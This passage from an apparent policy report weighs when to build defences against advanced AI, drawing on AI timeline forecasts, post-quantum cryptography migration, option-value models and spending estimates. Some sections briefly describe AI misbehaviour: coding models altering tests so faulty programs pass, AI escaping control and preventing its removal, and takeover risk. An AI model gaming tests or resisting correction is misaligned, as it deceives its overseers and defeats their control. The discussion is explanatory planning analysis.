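Different ways of setting the threshold lead to different advice. According to *Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration* (2026), the researcher Baradziej compared four families of timing model and traced their disagreements to three choices. The first is whether to represent the threat's arrival with a single date or something richer. The second is the discount rate, which sets how much less a future loss counts than a present one. The third is whether the harm happens when an eavesdropper copies the data or only when someone reads it. A bank that heavily discounts losses fifteen years away, and counts no harm from copying until someone breaks the encryption, can honestly conclude that it should wait.

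### Choosing the right danger to time

Ord's distribution gives dates for transformative AI. A planner who used them for a harm that can come earlier, such as an attack with an AI-designed virus, would overestimate the time available.

The correction can be large. If the AI needed for some attack will arrive four years before transformative AI, a defence that takes five years to build will be ready in time only if transformative AI is more than nine years away. On Ord's figures, again assuming the probability of arrival rises evenly between the fifth and twelfth years, the chance of that is about 63%, compared with an 80% chance that transformative AI is more than five years away. The four-year gap is hypothetical, and nobody has a good estimate of the real gap for most harms.

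Some harms may come later. Ord told the podcast host Wiblin in July 2026 that even a newly trained superintelligent system might be like a brilliant new graduate, needing between six months and 20 years, depending on the job, to work at a senior level. If he is right, there is more time to prepare for mass unemployment than for AI-assisted attacks, which need only a few capable users.

### How far the forecasts of 2026 disagree

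The forecasts below are for different levels of AI, so part of the spread comes from their definitions.

| Forecaster | What has to arrive | When |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, as Ord reports | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030, with a 10% chance by 2027 |
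| Ord | Transformative AI | Median 2038 |
| Ege Erdil, as Ord reports | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 |
| Experts surveyed in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if it comes before 2100 |

The experts in the last row give that AI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, which makes the overall chance by 2039 about 20%. On their forecast, a five-year defence begun in 2034 would have about an 80% chance of being ready in time, roughly the same chance that Ord's figures give to one begun now. On the forecast by Lifland and colleagues, a thirteen-month defence begun in December 2026 would have between a 35% and a 65% chance of being ready in time, and a five-year defence begun then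 would have a lower chance.

Kokotajlo is one of Lifland's co-authors, so the first two rows also show how much an opinion can change within a year. The main cause of the change was an estimate by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. METR judged that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate, and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model gave a less than 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. If nobody deliberately slows development, they now expect that by the end of 2027 there will be an AI so good at research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it.

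Ord disagrees about what happens next. He told Wiblin in their interview that AI improving itself probably won't set off an explosion of progress, though he found one credible. Much depends on whether better AI comes mainly from many small adjustments, which current models may be able to find, or from rare new ideas, which he thought they had not yet proved able to produce. His median estimate for transformative AI was still 2038, and he could not rule it out within nine months.

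Neither camp has forecast well enough to justify ignoring the other. Lifland's group was surprised by how fast AI progressed in autumn 2026, and the panel also underestimated the pace. In April and May its experts expected the best AI at the end of the year to complete software tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80% reliability. Before the survey closed, METR reported a model that managed 3.1 hours. Forecasters have also changed direction together. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* finds that only one of the people it tracks moved their forecast earlier during 2025, while everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

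Ord suggests averaging the distributions of forecasters who disagree. If a planner gives equal weight to Ord's figures and to a 50% chance of arrival before 2028, the chance of arrival within five years is at least 35%, so a defence that takes five years to prepare and is begun now has at most a 65% chance of being ready in time. This estimate is rough because the forecasts use different definitions. But Ord's figures and the panel's both predate METR's estimate, so by December 2026 the 80% chance based on Ord's figures alone was probably too hopeful.

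Broad uncertainty about timing does not justify choosing the most convenient date. Ord compares a minister who does so to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He also doubts that the uncertainty will clear up in time, because the evidence that settles the date may be the event itself. Waiting longer does have one advantage, which economists call option value. People who keep a choice open may learn enough to make a better one. The value of waiting depends on the defence, because some kinds of work benefit far more than others from an early start.

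### Thirty years of preparing for quantum computers

Post-quantum cryptography consists of encryption methods designed to withstand attack by quantum computers. It is a rare case of a defence that people built against a machine that did not exist, and its history gives real values for b and r.

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published a method by which a large quantum computer could solve the problems underlying most public-key cryptography. No machine could run it at a useful scale. Cryptographers looked for other mathematical problems to build codes on, and in 2006 held the first international workshop on post-quantum cryptography in Leuven, Belgium. In 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened a public contest for new standards. Researchers submitted designs and spent years trying to break one another's. NIST named its first choices in 2022. It published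 three finished standards on 13 August 2024, according to Mondaq's *Migrating from Traditional Algorithms to Post-Quantum Cryptography*.

The contest to choose quantum-resistant cryptography standards took eight years, and deployment will take longer. A 2022 presidential memorandum set a goal of moving US systems off vulnerable cryptography by 2035, eleven years after the standards came out, according to slides by Stern (2026) of the NSA. If the US had waited for a working quantum computer before opening the contest, and both stages had taken as long, it would have spent nineteen years using cryptography that its enemies could break.

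In June 2026 the White House brought part of the work forward. *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026) told federal agencies to move their most important systems to quantum-resistant methods for exchanging secret keys by the end of 2030 and for digital signatures in 2031. The remaining systems have until 2035. Changing key exchange first fits Mosca's reasoning, because an eavesdropper can copy messages today and decrypt them once a capable quantum computer exists, while forging signatures has to wait for that computer. As far as anyone knew, no such computer existed, though Vought wrote that one might appear in the coming decade. National security systems follow separate rules, which require new purchases to use quantum-resistant methods from 1 January 2027.

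The memo also shows why deployment is slow. Agencies spend most of the first phase, in 2026 and 2027, finding out where they use cryptography, because the code sits inside door-access systems, cloud services, identity cards and software bought from other companies. They then run pilot projects before starting the main replacement. Some old systems cannot run the new methods, so agencies have to replace them or switch them off.

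The right deadline depends on how long the data must stay secret. *GAUGE* allows three years for migration on top of the 2035 date and estimates the chance that a code-breaking quantum computer will arrive while the data still has to stay secret. The chance is about 18% for data that must stay secret for five years and about 83% for data that must stay secret for thirty. By that estimate, the 2035 deadline is tolerable for a quarterly sales report but far too late for the identity of a spy.

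### The weaknesses AI found in 2026

Everyone making these plans was mainly trying to estimate when a quantum computer would arrive. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Their researchers had been testing unreleased AI models. The companies had told the US government, and they withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

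NIST's new standards rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that the flaws probably affect the same older systems that post-quantum cryptography was meant to replace. So a defence built against quantum computers was available against a danger from AI. It could serve both purposes because it replaces the vulnerable codes, whatever kind of machine is attacking them. An agency that tracked who was building quantum computers would not have helped against the danger from AI.

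This was partly luck, since AI could instead have found a practical flaw in the new methods. It had already produced results against some of them. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme that no production system depended on. In November the company released unrelated results about the mathematics behind two of NIST's standards. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) judged that the November attack was far from practical and needed vastly more computation than older attacks, but the group expected people to improve it. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, quotes Anthropic as saying it was "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long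 run.

The outside cryptographers recommended continuing with the change, because delay would leave people relying on older systems that are easier to break. They also asked NIST to standardise more methods based on different mathematics. The federal list in June included a backup signature method in case the others failed, but only one finished standard for agreeing on keys. Organisations can add protection by combining an old method with a new one, so that an attacker has to break both, though this adds complexity. They can also build systems that let an administrator switch methods by changing a setting. That costs money now, but it shortens r for the next replacement, even if nobody has yet seen a reason for one.

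The defence was only half ready, however. Its builders had finished the main standards two years earlier, but the June schedule gave the most important federal systems four more years to change over and the rest nine. On 2 December the NSA urged the operators of national security systems to move faster. The same day, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the government's call for everyone to change as soon as possible. Nobody outside a small group can say whether there is enough time, because that depends on how soon someone else finds the same weaknesses and turns them into a working attack. AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between when an ability first appears and when it becomes widely available the "adaptation buffer".

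Anthropic and OpenAI also brought forward the change to their own systems, from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing sooner. If they manage it, much of the original schedule will have reflected priorities rather than technical difficulty. But they are rich software companies with many skilled engineers. A water company may have control equipment that nobody can update, and the NSA advises owners of such equipment to work out which of it matters most. Haste also carries risks, and Otto reports that the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommended a measured approach for most users.

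Even a company that meets the 2027 date will protect only what it sends after the change. If an eavesdropper copied a message in 2025 that has to stay secret until 2045, the old encryption has to hold for another nineteen years.

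## Choosing what to build early when advanced AI may be far off

Cryptographers could start on post-quantum encryption decades early because Shor had shown which mathematical problems they needed to stop relying on. By contrast, people who worried about advanced AI in 2014 didn't know what kind of system it would be or how it would go wrong, and the typical expert in one survey gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040. They therefore had to decide which work to do straight away and which to leave until the danger was clearer.

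### What decades of warning are good for

Ord wrote about this choice in 2014 for the Global Priorities Project, long before he made the forecasts of transformative AI described above. He thought the value of an hour's work could easily change tenfold depending on when someone did it. He gave one reason to wait, which he called nearsightedness, and four reasons to start early: course setting, self-improvement, growth and serial depth.

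Distant dangers are hard to foresee. Someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safe may find that a different danger mattered more, that regulation would have helped more than research, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Waiting reduces the chance of wasting work in these ways.

Course setting is work that changes the direction of other work. If a charity is training specialists to deal with AI-assisted hacking when it should be training them to deal with engineered viruses, discovering this in the first year instead of the tenth avoids about nine years of misdirected training.

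Ord uses "self-improvement" to mean a lasting gain in ability that takes little to maintain. A civil servant who learns at 30 how developers train AI models can use that knowledge for the rest of their career. An organisation that fixes its management early benefits in the same way.

Growth means using work now to get more work later. A professor who trains five AI safety researchers may end up with 25 in the field if each of the five does the same. Ord thought an hour spent building a movement could produce a hundred hours of later work, but he warned that a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse.

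Serial depth is the number of steps that people have to take one after another. Researchers must decide what counts as deception by an AI before they can design a test for it, and they need the test before they can compare ways of preventing it. Hiring three times as many people would not let them do all three steps at once. Ord was least sure about this factor, because the business examples he knew of suggested starting only a couple of years ahead.

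Ord concluded that research on a specific danger might be worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as later, while work on growth or direction might be worth ten times as much. He made exceptions for early research that would show whether a danger was credible, attract academics or help with recruitment. These multipliers were guesses, and he presented them only as plausible.

The choice of what to build early also depends on how long the wait is. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) puts the past growth of effective altruism, a movement that many AI safety researchers came from, at between 10% and 25% a year. A group growing at 20% a year becomes about 95 times as large in 25 years, six times as large in ten, and less than twice as large in three. So recruitment loses most of its advantage as the expected arrival of dangerous AI gets closer. Research on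 specific problems becomes more useful, because people can see more clearly what they are dealing with.

### What gains and what loses from an early start

Ord's factors affect different kinds of preparation differently.

| Kind of work | What an early start gains | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Founding a research field | Students become teachers, so the number of trained people compounds | The field forms around the wrong questions |
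| Theory | There is time for a long series of results, each building on the last | The theory describes systems that nobody builds |
| Tools tied to one kind of AI model | Protection soon, and practice for the people who make them | Developers switch to another kind of model |
| Institutions | Staff, legal powers and public trust take years to acquire | Funding or political support runs out before the danger comes |
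| Stockpiles | Protection from the day the store is full | Supplies expire, or suit the wrong danger |

Within each row, general-purpose work stays useful longer than specific work. A good respirator filters out viruses that nobody has designed yet, while a vaccine against one virus may do nothing against the next. A factory that can switch between vaccines falls between the two. It costs more to maintain than a warehouse, but its owners don't have to guess the pathogen in advance.

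Tools that work on only one kind of model seem to be the worst thing to build early. They can still be worth building if that kind of model turns out to be the dangerous one, or if their builders learn something they can use again.

### What became of the early safety research

Some AI safety research from before 2018 is now part of ordinary AI development. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues asked people which of two short clips of a simulated robot was better. They trained a second model to predict the answers and used its predictions to reward the robot. After about 900 comparisons the robot could do a backflip, a task that is hard to score with a hand-written rule. OpenAI later used the same approach on text, and it became a standard step in training chatbots.

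Christiano wrote in 2023 that he still stood behind this work. He disagreed with critics who argued that it did more harm than good by making AI products more useful and so speeding up the industry. But he also warned against treating every advance in the method as an advance in alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, used the example of a cleaning robot to illustrate problems such as reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing the task. The robot might cover up a mess instead of cleaning it. Coding models now do something similar when they alter a test so that a faulty program passes. The paper's description of reward hacking still applies, even though the systems are quite different.

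Other work contributed to later research only through the people who did it. In 2017 Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert published a way to see what a given part of an image-recognition network responds to, by gradually adjusting a picture until that part reacts strongly. The technique does not transfer easily to language models, because a word cannot be adjusted gradually as a pixel can. Researchers had to develop other tools for looking inside language models, and Olah went on to lead some of that work at Anthropic.

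Some research lost more of its relevance when developers changed how they build AI. Many early researchers pictured a system that would learn by trial and error to maximise a score. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong proved that some programs of that kind could be interrupted repeatedly without learning to avoid it. A modern language model learns from text about being switched off before it is trained with rewards, so the proof is little help in predicting how it will behave. Forethought also notes that learning from human text gives models a deep understanding of human values, which may make them easier to train safely than a system that has only learned to win a strategy game.

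The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, tried to avoid this problem by working on theory that would apply however people built AI. Its 2014 agenda covered how an ideal reasoner should make decisions and how to design a system that lets people correct it. A 2015 paper called such a system "corrigible", a term researchers still use, but presented no design that met all the requirements it set out. MIRI reported in 2020 that a newer line of research, begun in 2017, had largely failed. In 2024 it put policy and public communication ahead of research because it thought technical work was very unlikely to succeed in time.

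These are well-known cases, and nobody has kept a full count of the projects that led nowhere. They fit Ord's warning about nearsightedness fairly well, but they don't confirm his figure of one tenth. It is also hard to know what would have happened without the successful projects. Somebody might have thought of training chatbots on human preferences in 2020 anyway, when the need was more obvious, and little would have been lost by the delay.

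Founding new fields seems to have worked better. Ord recalls that about ten years ago he did not know what the political scientist Allan Dafoe meant by "AI governance", and the field now has hundreds of practitioners. Twelve years after Ord's 2014 essay, an editor of the Effective Altruism Forum promoted it again and asked whether people should have put more into growth. One reader answered that the movement still lacked enough of the talent and power needed for big problems.

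Ord now thinks direct work on AI safety has extra value while few people are doing it, but he also thinks people preparing for transformative AI probably undervalue projects that need five years or more. He once believed there was no time to write another book. He now reasons that a book takes about five years to have an effect, so on his forecast it keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had.

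### Whether to work on the near case first

A common argument against long projects is that people should act as though dangerous AI is close, and change plans if it doesn't arrive soon. If it is close, they have to do the relevant work now, and if it is far away, they will have time to do the rest later. Few people are preparing for the near case, which makes each of them more valuable, and it is easier to design a defence for AI that resembles today's.

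Leaving a project until later works if it would take about as long whenever it started and would still finish well before the danger. It fails for longer projects. Suppose a small team has one project that takes three years and another that takes ten, and that advanced AI will arrive in either four years or twelve. If the team does the short project first, it finishes that one in time in both cases, but the long project ends in year 13, which is too late in both. The team may still be right to do the short project first, but it should take into account that this means giving up the long one.

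Forethought distinguishes how likely each arrival date is from leverage, which is how much good a person could do if that date is right. It compares cases in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. On short timelines, the risk of AI taking over is higher and fewer people are working on it, so there is more risk left to remove. On longer timelines, there are more trained people, more ways to spend money well, and more time to deal with other problems, such as a small group using AI to seize power.

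That last difference matters because preventing a takeover is worth more if the future afterwards is better. One Forethought researcher estimated that this future would be 29% better if advanced AI arrived in 2035 rather than 2027, and another estimated 54%. On those figures, reducing takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case is worth about as much as reducing it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case. Someone who could reduce the risk twice as much in the 2027 case should therefore still focus on 2027, unless they think 2035 is a good deal more likely.

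The researchers conclude that work against AI takeover probably matters most if advanced AI arrives in two to ten years. People who can start useful work today should focus on the early end of that range, and funders on the later end, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a hurry. Work on making the future better, assuming no takeover, probably matters most if advanced AI is more than ten years away.

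The numbers behind this are weak. The researchers describe many of them as guesses they cannot fully explain, and say that repeating the exercise on another day could have made the short timeline look best. Their estimates for 2045 also depend heavily on a belief that China would have more influence by then and that this would be bad. The reasoning is still useful without the numbers, because it shows that expecting advanced AI to arrive early does not by itself settle what to work on. A funder and an experienced researcher with the same forecast may have good reason to choose differently.

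### Leaving safety work until the end

Distant dangers are hard to see, which may be a reason to leave most safety work until powerful AI is nearly here. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, calls such late work endgame safety. In *"Endgame Safety" for AGI* (2023), he objects to postponing today's work until then, though he accepts that some late work is unavoidable because nobody can check code that does not exist yet.

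Researchers working just before advanced AI arrives would know more than researchers do now, but they would have to hurry because someone less careful might release a dangerous system first. Byrnes lists work that extra staff could do little to speed up. New concepts can take years to develop, and persuading other experts to accept them can take years more. People have to design, build and test supporting tools. New recruits need training, and the supply of good candidates is limited. Researchers might also discover too late to start again that the whole approach to building the AI was wrong.

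Some replies to Byrnes favour reaching the endgame sooner. In one commenter's example, three companies have the best AI and one of them cares mainly about safety, so perhaps a third of automated research goes to safety. Two years later there are eight such companies and the share is an eighth. That could happen, but only if AI can do good safety research and the safety-minded company uses it for that. Another commenter, who agrees with Byrnes, points out that safety researchers need some progress in AI to have anything realistic to test, though they already had plenty to work on.

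The disagreement now is mostly about whether AI will speed up safety research soon enough. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) argues that unfinished theory is worth producing even if humans will never have time to complete it, because AI systems doing research could start from it. Without it, people would rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. One critic answers that short timelines still cut the value of such work by perhaps a factor of ten, because it takes time away from work on existing systems and a mistaken theory could mislead the AI. Another doubts that companies would give computing power to research their leaders don't respect. A third replies that outside researchers could use publicly available models instead, but this is true only if companies keep selling access to their best ones.

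AI could also speed up the work that makes AI more powerful before it speeds up safety research. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* compares five areas of safety research with five areas of research on making AI more capable. It scores each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, such as how long the tasks take and how easily a researcher can tell whether something worked, then combines the scores using weights. A higher total means that AI should speed up the area sooner. The capability areas averaged 6.45 and the safety areas 5.21. The biggest reason for the gap was that results are easier to check in capability research. An engineer can measure at once whether a change makes training cheaper, but it is much harder to tell whether a theory of alignment is correct.

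The author spent about a week on this, combined personal scores with those of three chatbots, and warns that the result is sensitive to the weights. The groups also overlap. Testing for dangerous abilities scored 5.93, above the 5.37 for improving the basic training of models. One commenter disputes the scores for task length, arguing that when AI can do tasks that take a person a week, developers will need slow, difficult tests to measure further improvement, while many safety tasks will still be short.

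Lifland and colleagues' estimate of how much AI is speeding up overall progress makes the question urgent, but it doesn't give a separate figure for safety research. AI found the cryptographic weaknesses of 2026 in a field where mathematicians can check an attack. Safety researchers could benefit sooner if they framed more of their problems so that answers can be checked. The forecast recommends this, along with writing detailed project proposals that an AI could carry out. Companies could help by giving safety researchers a new model for a month before using it to build the next one. These are good uses of the time before AI can do most of the research, and they lose little value if that time turns out to be long.

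### When waiting pays

Waiting has option value only if people will learn something in the meantime and can still act on it. In an invented example, a government is deciding whether to let hospitals hand over diagnosis to a new AI system. If the system is sound, it will bring $10 billion of benefit in each of two periods. There is a 20% chance that it has a hidden fault and will do $30 billion of net damage in each period of use. For simplicity, money counts the same in both periods.

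Suppose hospitals dismiss their diagnosticians and cannot go back. Adopting the system now has an 80% chance of gaining $20 billion and a 20% chance of losing $60 billion, so it is worth $4 billion on average. If the government waits one period while researchers find out whether the fault exists, it has an 80% chance of gaining $10 billion, which is worth $8 billion on average. The option value of waiting is the extra $4 billion.

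If hospitals can reverse the adoption, they would find the fault in the first period and stop. Adopting now is then worth 80% of $20 billion minus 20% of $30 billion, or $10 billion, and waiting is worse. Waiting is also worse if only real use can reveal the fault, because the government would learn nothing and face the same gamble a period later, with less to gain.

| Situation | Adopt now | Wait one period |
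|---|---|---|
| Hospitals cannot go back, and research can reveal the fault | $4bn | $8bn |
| Hospitals can go back, and research can reveal the fault | $10bn | $8bn |
| Hospitals cannot go back, and only use can reveal the fault | $4bn | $2bn |

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model a more detailed version of the first situation. A new technology's productivity grows faster than the old one's, and every sector can adopt it, but it may cause a disaster. If that happens, some sectors that have adopted the technology cannot stop using it. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one will ever occur. They find that society should adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later, starting with the sectors where it could do the least damage.

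One illustration assumes a 20% chance that the disaster is possible, an average wait of 20 years before it occurs if it is, and a 50% chance that each sector gets stuck with the technology. After 20 years without trouble, the 20% falls to about 8%. Adoption should take about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8 points. This result is counterintuitive, but it follows from the assumption that a more capable technology also does more damage. Its benefits also grow so fast that a short delay sacrifices relatively little. If the damage is small compared with the benefits, faster growth favours faster adoption.

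In this model, companies would adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use or keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. They caution that the results depend on uncertain numbers. They also note that faster adoption can be best if regulation or something else can prevent misuse, so a good defence may shorten the wait as well as reduce the harm.

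Their planner learns about the danger just by waiting. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that people learn only by using the technology, and that wider use makes them more likely to notice a problem. Under these assumptions, it is often best to adopt quickly if adoption can be reversed, even when the odds look somewhat unfavourable. If it can't be reversed, partial adoption may be best. In the hospital example, if the chance of finding the fault equals the share of hospitals using the system, the government does best by starting with two-thirds of the hospitals, which is worth about $4.7 billion.

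Gans says he is mainly concerned with harms that have precedents, such as lost jobs, misinformation and weaker cybersecurity. Learning from use makes sense for those harms, because early problems are likely to be small enough to survive. It is a poor way to learn whether an AI model can help somebody start a pandemic, since the first clear sign could be the pandemic itself. For a harm like that, laboratory tests are worth waiting for, even though they are imperfect.

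Starting a defence early with its slow but inexpensive parts can capture most of the benefit of both acting early and waiting. Suppose a vaccine plant costs $10 billion and would prevent $60 billion of losses from a danger that has a 20% chance of being real. Building it now is worth $2 billion on average, while waiting for proof is worth nothing if the plant then comes too late. But if the design and permits cost only $1 billion of the total and cause most of the delay, the government could pay for those now and build the rest only if the danger proves real. That plan is worth $9.2 billion on average, provided the evidence arrives early enough to finish the plant.

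### How much to spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones tries to estimate a total budget for reducing the risk that AI kills everyone. He starts from the $10 million that US agencies commonly use as the value of a life when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person.

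How much of that to spend depends on what the money can achieve. If s is the best share of income to spend, then

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones first tries an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1% and a life valued at 180 years of average consumption. Multiplying these gives 0.018, so by this calculation people should spend about 1.8% of income on reducing the risk.

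His full calculation lets effectiveness change as spending rises, and uses these assumptions.

| Assumption | Main case | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction with no spending | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of the risk that money could ever remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of that removable risk that a whole year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of a remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90–270 |
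| Years until the danger | 10 | 5–20 |
| Value placed on future generations | None | None |

In Jones's main case, the best spending level is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Halving the initial risk lowers the best share to 8.3% of GDP. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with input values drawn from ranges, and the best share averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%.

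The best budget is zero when the risk is very small or when spending does little to reduce it. If spending is five times less effective than in the main case, the best budget falls from 15.8% of GDP to zero. Nobody has measured how effective it would be, and the ranges in the simulations are assumed, so the 8.1% average is poor grounds for a budget of that size. Jones has a better case for his more modest conclusion, reported by Gilson (2026), that the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, and that the right amount is far more than anyone is spending now. That conclusion does not depend on any concern for future generations. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes.

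The calculation doesn't cover what to buy or in what order. It treats the years before the danger as one period, so it counts a dollar spent in the first year as doing as much good as one spent in the last. In practice, the first few billion dollars might be best spent on training people and testing which defences work, since the value of the remaining money depends on having effective defences to buy.

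### Defences that suit many futures

A planner can look for defences that would help in many different cases instead of trying to guess which AI will be dangerous and when. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives a method for finding them. It divides the path to harm into five steps: someone develops an AI ability, the ability spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes a first harm, and wider damage follows. Developers and governments can act on the first two steps by changing the AI or restricting access to it. Bernardi and colleagues concentrate on the other three because they expect restrictions to become harder to maintain as training gets cheaper and more people can build capable systems.

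In their terms, avoiding a harm means making the dangerous use harder or less attractive. Defending means stopping that use from succeeding, which is narrower than what this report usually means by defence. Remedying means limiting the damage once the first harm has happened. They apply these terms to three threats.

| Threat | Avoid | Defend | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made material used to manipulate an election | Make election interference a crime | Label the origin of images and recordings | Investigate openly, and rerun the vote in extreme cases |
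| AI-assisted attack on power or water systems | Agree with other countries to track and prosecute attackers | Use AI to find and fix software flaws | Keep backup power, and practise restarting the grid |
| People gradually hand important decisions to AI | Limit automation in high-stakes jobs until the systems prove trustworthy | Require human approval, and protect whistleblowers | Remove harmful AI systems from their roles |

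Measures that act near the point of harm often depend least on forecasts. A backup generator can keep a hospital working after an AI-assisted attack, an ordinary attack or a storm, so it is useful whether advanced AI arrives in 2028 or 2045, and even if no AI-assisted attack ever happens. By contrast, a filter that recognises the output of one image generator may stop working when the next one comes out.

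This approach works less well for loss of control. An AI that has escaped human control may prevent people from removing it from its job, and extinction has no remedy. Preventing these harms depends almost entirely on the earlier steps, including how developers train the AI, and that work is the hardest to do well long before advanced AI exists. Choosing only defences that suit every future would therefore leave out some of the gravest harms.

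Bernardi and colleagues say their examples are meant to prompt ideas, and they do not rank the measures or estimate their costs. They recommend a repeating cycle of assessing the risks, choosing responses, putting them in place and measuring whether they work. This makes it easier to correct early mistakes, provided someone is responsible for the measuring.

Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose a way to find gaps in a country's preparedness before a disaster. They look at how exposed the country is to a danger, how well it could cope with an immediate shock, and what it is doing to prepare for the longer term. In a trial using public data on Australia, they found that the country might benefit from better stockpiles and supply chains for health emergencies, and from screening purchases of materials that could go into chemical or biological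 weapons. They did not give Australia an overall score because, without an agreed standard or comparable results from other countries, they could not tell whether it was prepared enough.

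## Getting action without an example to point to

A government can know which defence to buy and roughly what to spend, and still not buy it. After a flood, a politician who wants a higher river wall can point to ruined houses, but someone who wants money for defences against an AI-enabled pandemic has no comparable damage to point to. The lack of an example affects what people expect, what voters reward and how much proof lawmakers ask for.

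### What people learn from living with a danger

People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can remember cases of it. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this the availability heuristic. It works fairly well for common events, but not for events that have never happened, because nobody can remember a case of them.

People also judge the same odds differently depending on how they learned them. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues asked 100 students in Haifa to choose between gambles for small amounts of real money. Half read the odds. The other half saw two buttons on a screen, and each press showed one outcome drawn from that button's gamble. They could press as often as they liked before choosing which gamble to play for money.

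One of the six problems resembled buying insurance. Students could accept a certain loss of 3 points or take a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Of the students who had read the odds, 64% chose the certain loss, compared with only 28% of those who had pressed the buttons. The two groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points across all six problems, and in every one the button-pressers chose as if they gave the rare outcome too little weight.

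Much of this came from stopping early. The median student pressed 15 times in total, or about seven times per button, and seven presses have a 48% chance of missing an outcome that occurs one time in ten. Of the students who pressed buttons, 78% saw the rare outcome less often than its true odds predict. Fox and Hadar argued that this bad luck in sampling explains the whole effect. *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) argues that people underweight rare events more than sampling luck can explain.

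That dispute hardly matters for an unprecedented harm, because nobody's sample contains a case. Someone who has used chatbots every day for four years has done so thousands of times without experiencing such a harm. That person would naturally feel safe, although those four years are weak evidence of safety.

In the same experiment, students who read the odds chose as if they gave rare events too much weight. Hertwig and colleagues use this difference between reading the odds and learning them from experience to explain why parents and doctors can disagree about vaccination. Parents read that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure after the vaccine, while doctors know the same figure but have also seen many children who were fine. An engineer who works with AI models all day and a person who has only read about AI disasters may disagree for the same reason, and neither is likely to have the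 odds right.

A recent example can prompt people to spend their own money on protection, as flood insurance shows. American homeowners decide each year whether to buy it. The federal government sets the price and doesn't raise it for a house that has just flooded. Flood maps are public and most places have decades of records, so owners learn little from one more flood that they couldn't have found out already. *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher, 2014) tracked purchases across the country for 18 years. After a large flood, the share of people with insurance in the affected communities rose by as much as 9%. It then fell steadily, and after nine years the effect was no longer detectable.

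Some owners probably forgot the flood. Others moved away, and the people who replaced them had not experienced it. Gallagher could not tell who had dropped a policy, but insurance take-up fell back faster in communities with growing populations, which suggests that newcomers were part of the reason for the decline.

Communities that did not flood but received the same local television as a flooded one also bought more insurance. The increase was about a third as large as in flooded communities and lasted six years. It was no larger when the two communities had very similar flood histories. So an example from elsewhere can prompt people to act, but they don't seem to check how relevant it is to them. A heavily covered AI incident could likewise push people towards defences against the wrong danger.

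Declining to insure is not always a mistake, since the price was 30–40% above the expected damage. Even so, Choi, Diffenbaugh and Burke cite estimates that more than two-thirds of flood-exposed properties in the United States have no flood insurance, despite the many floods in the past. That figure is discouraging for anyone who expects the first AI catastrophe to get people to prepare.

### What voters reward

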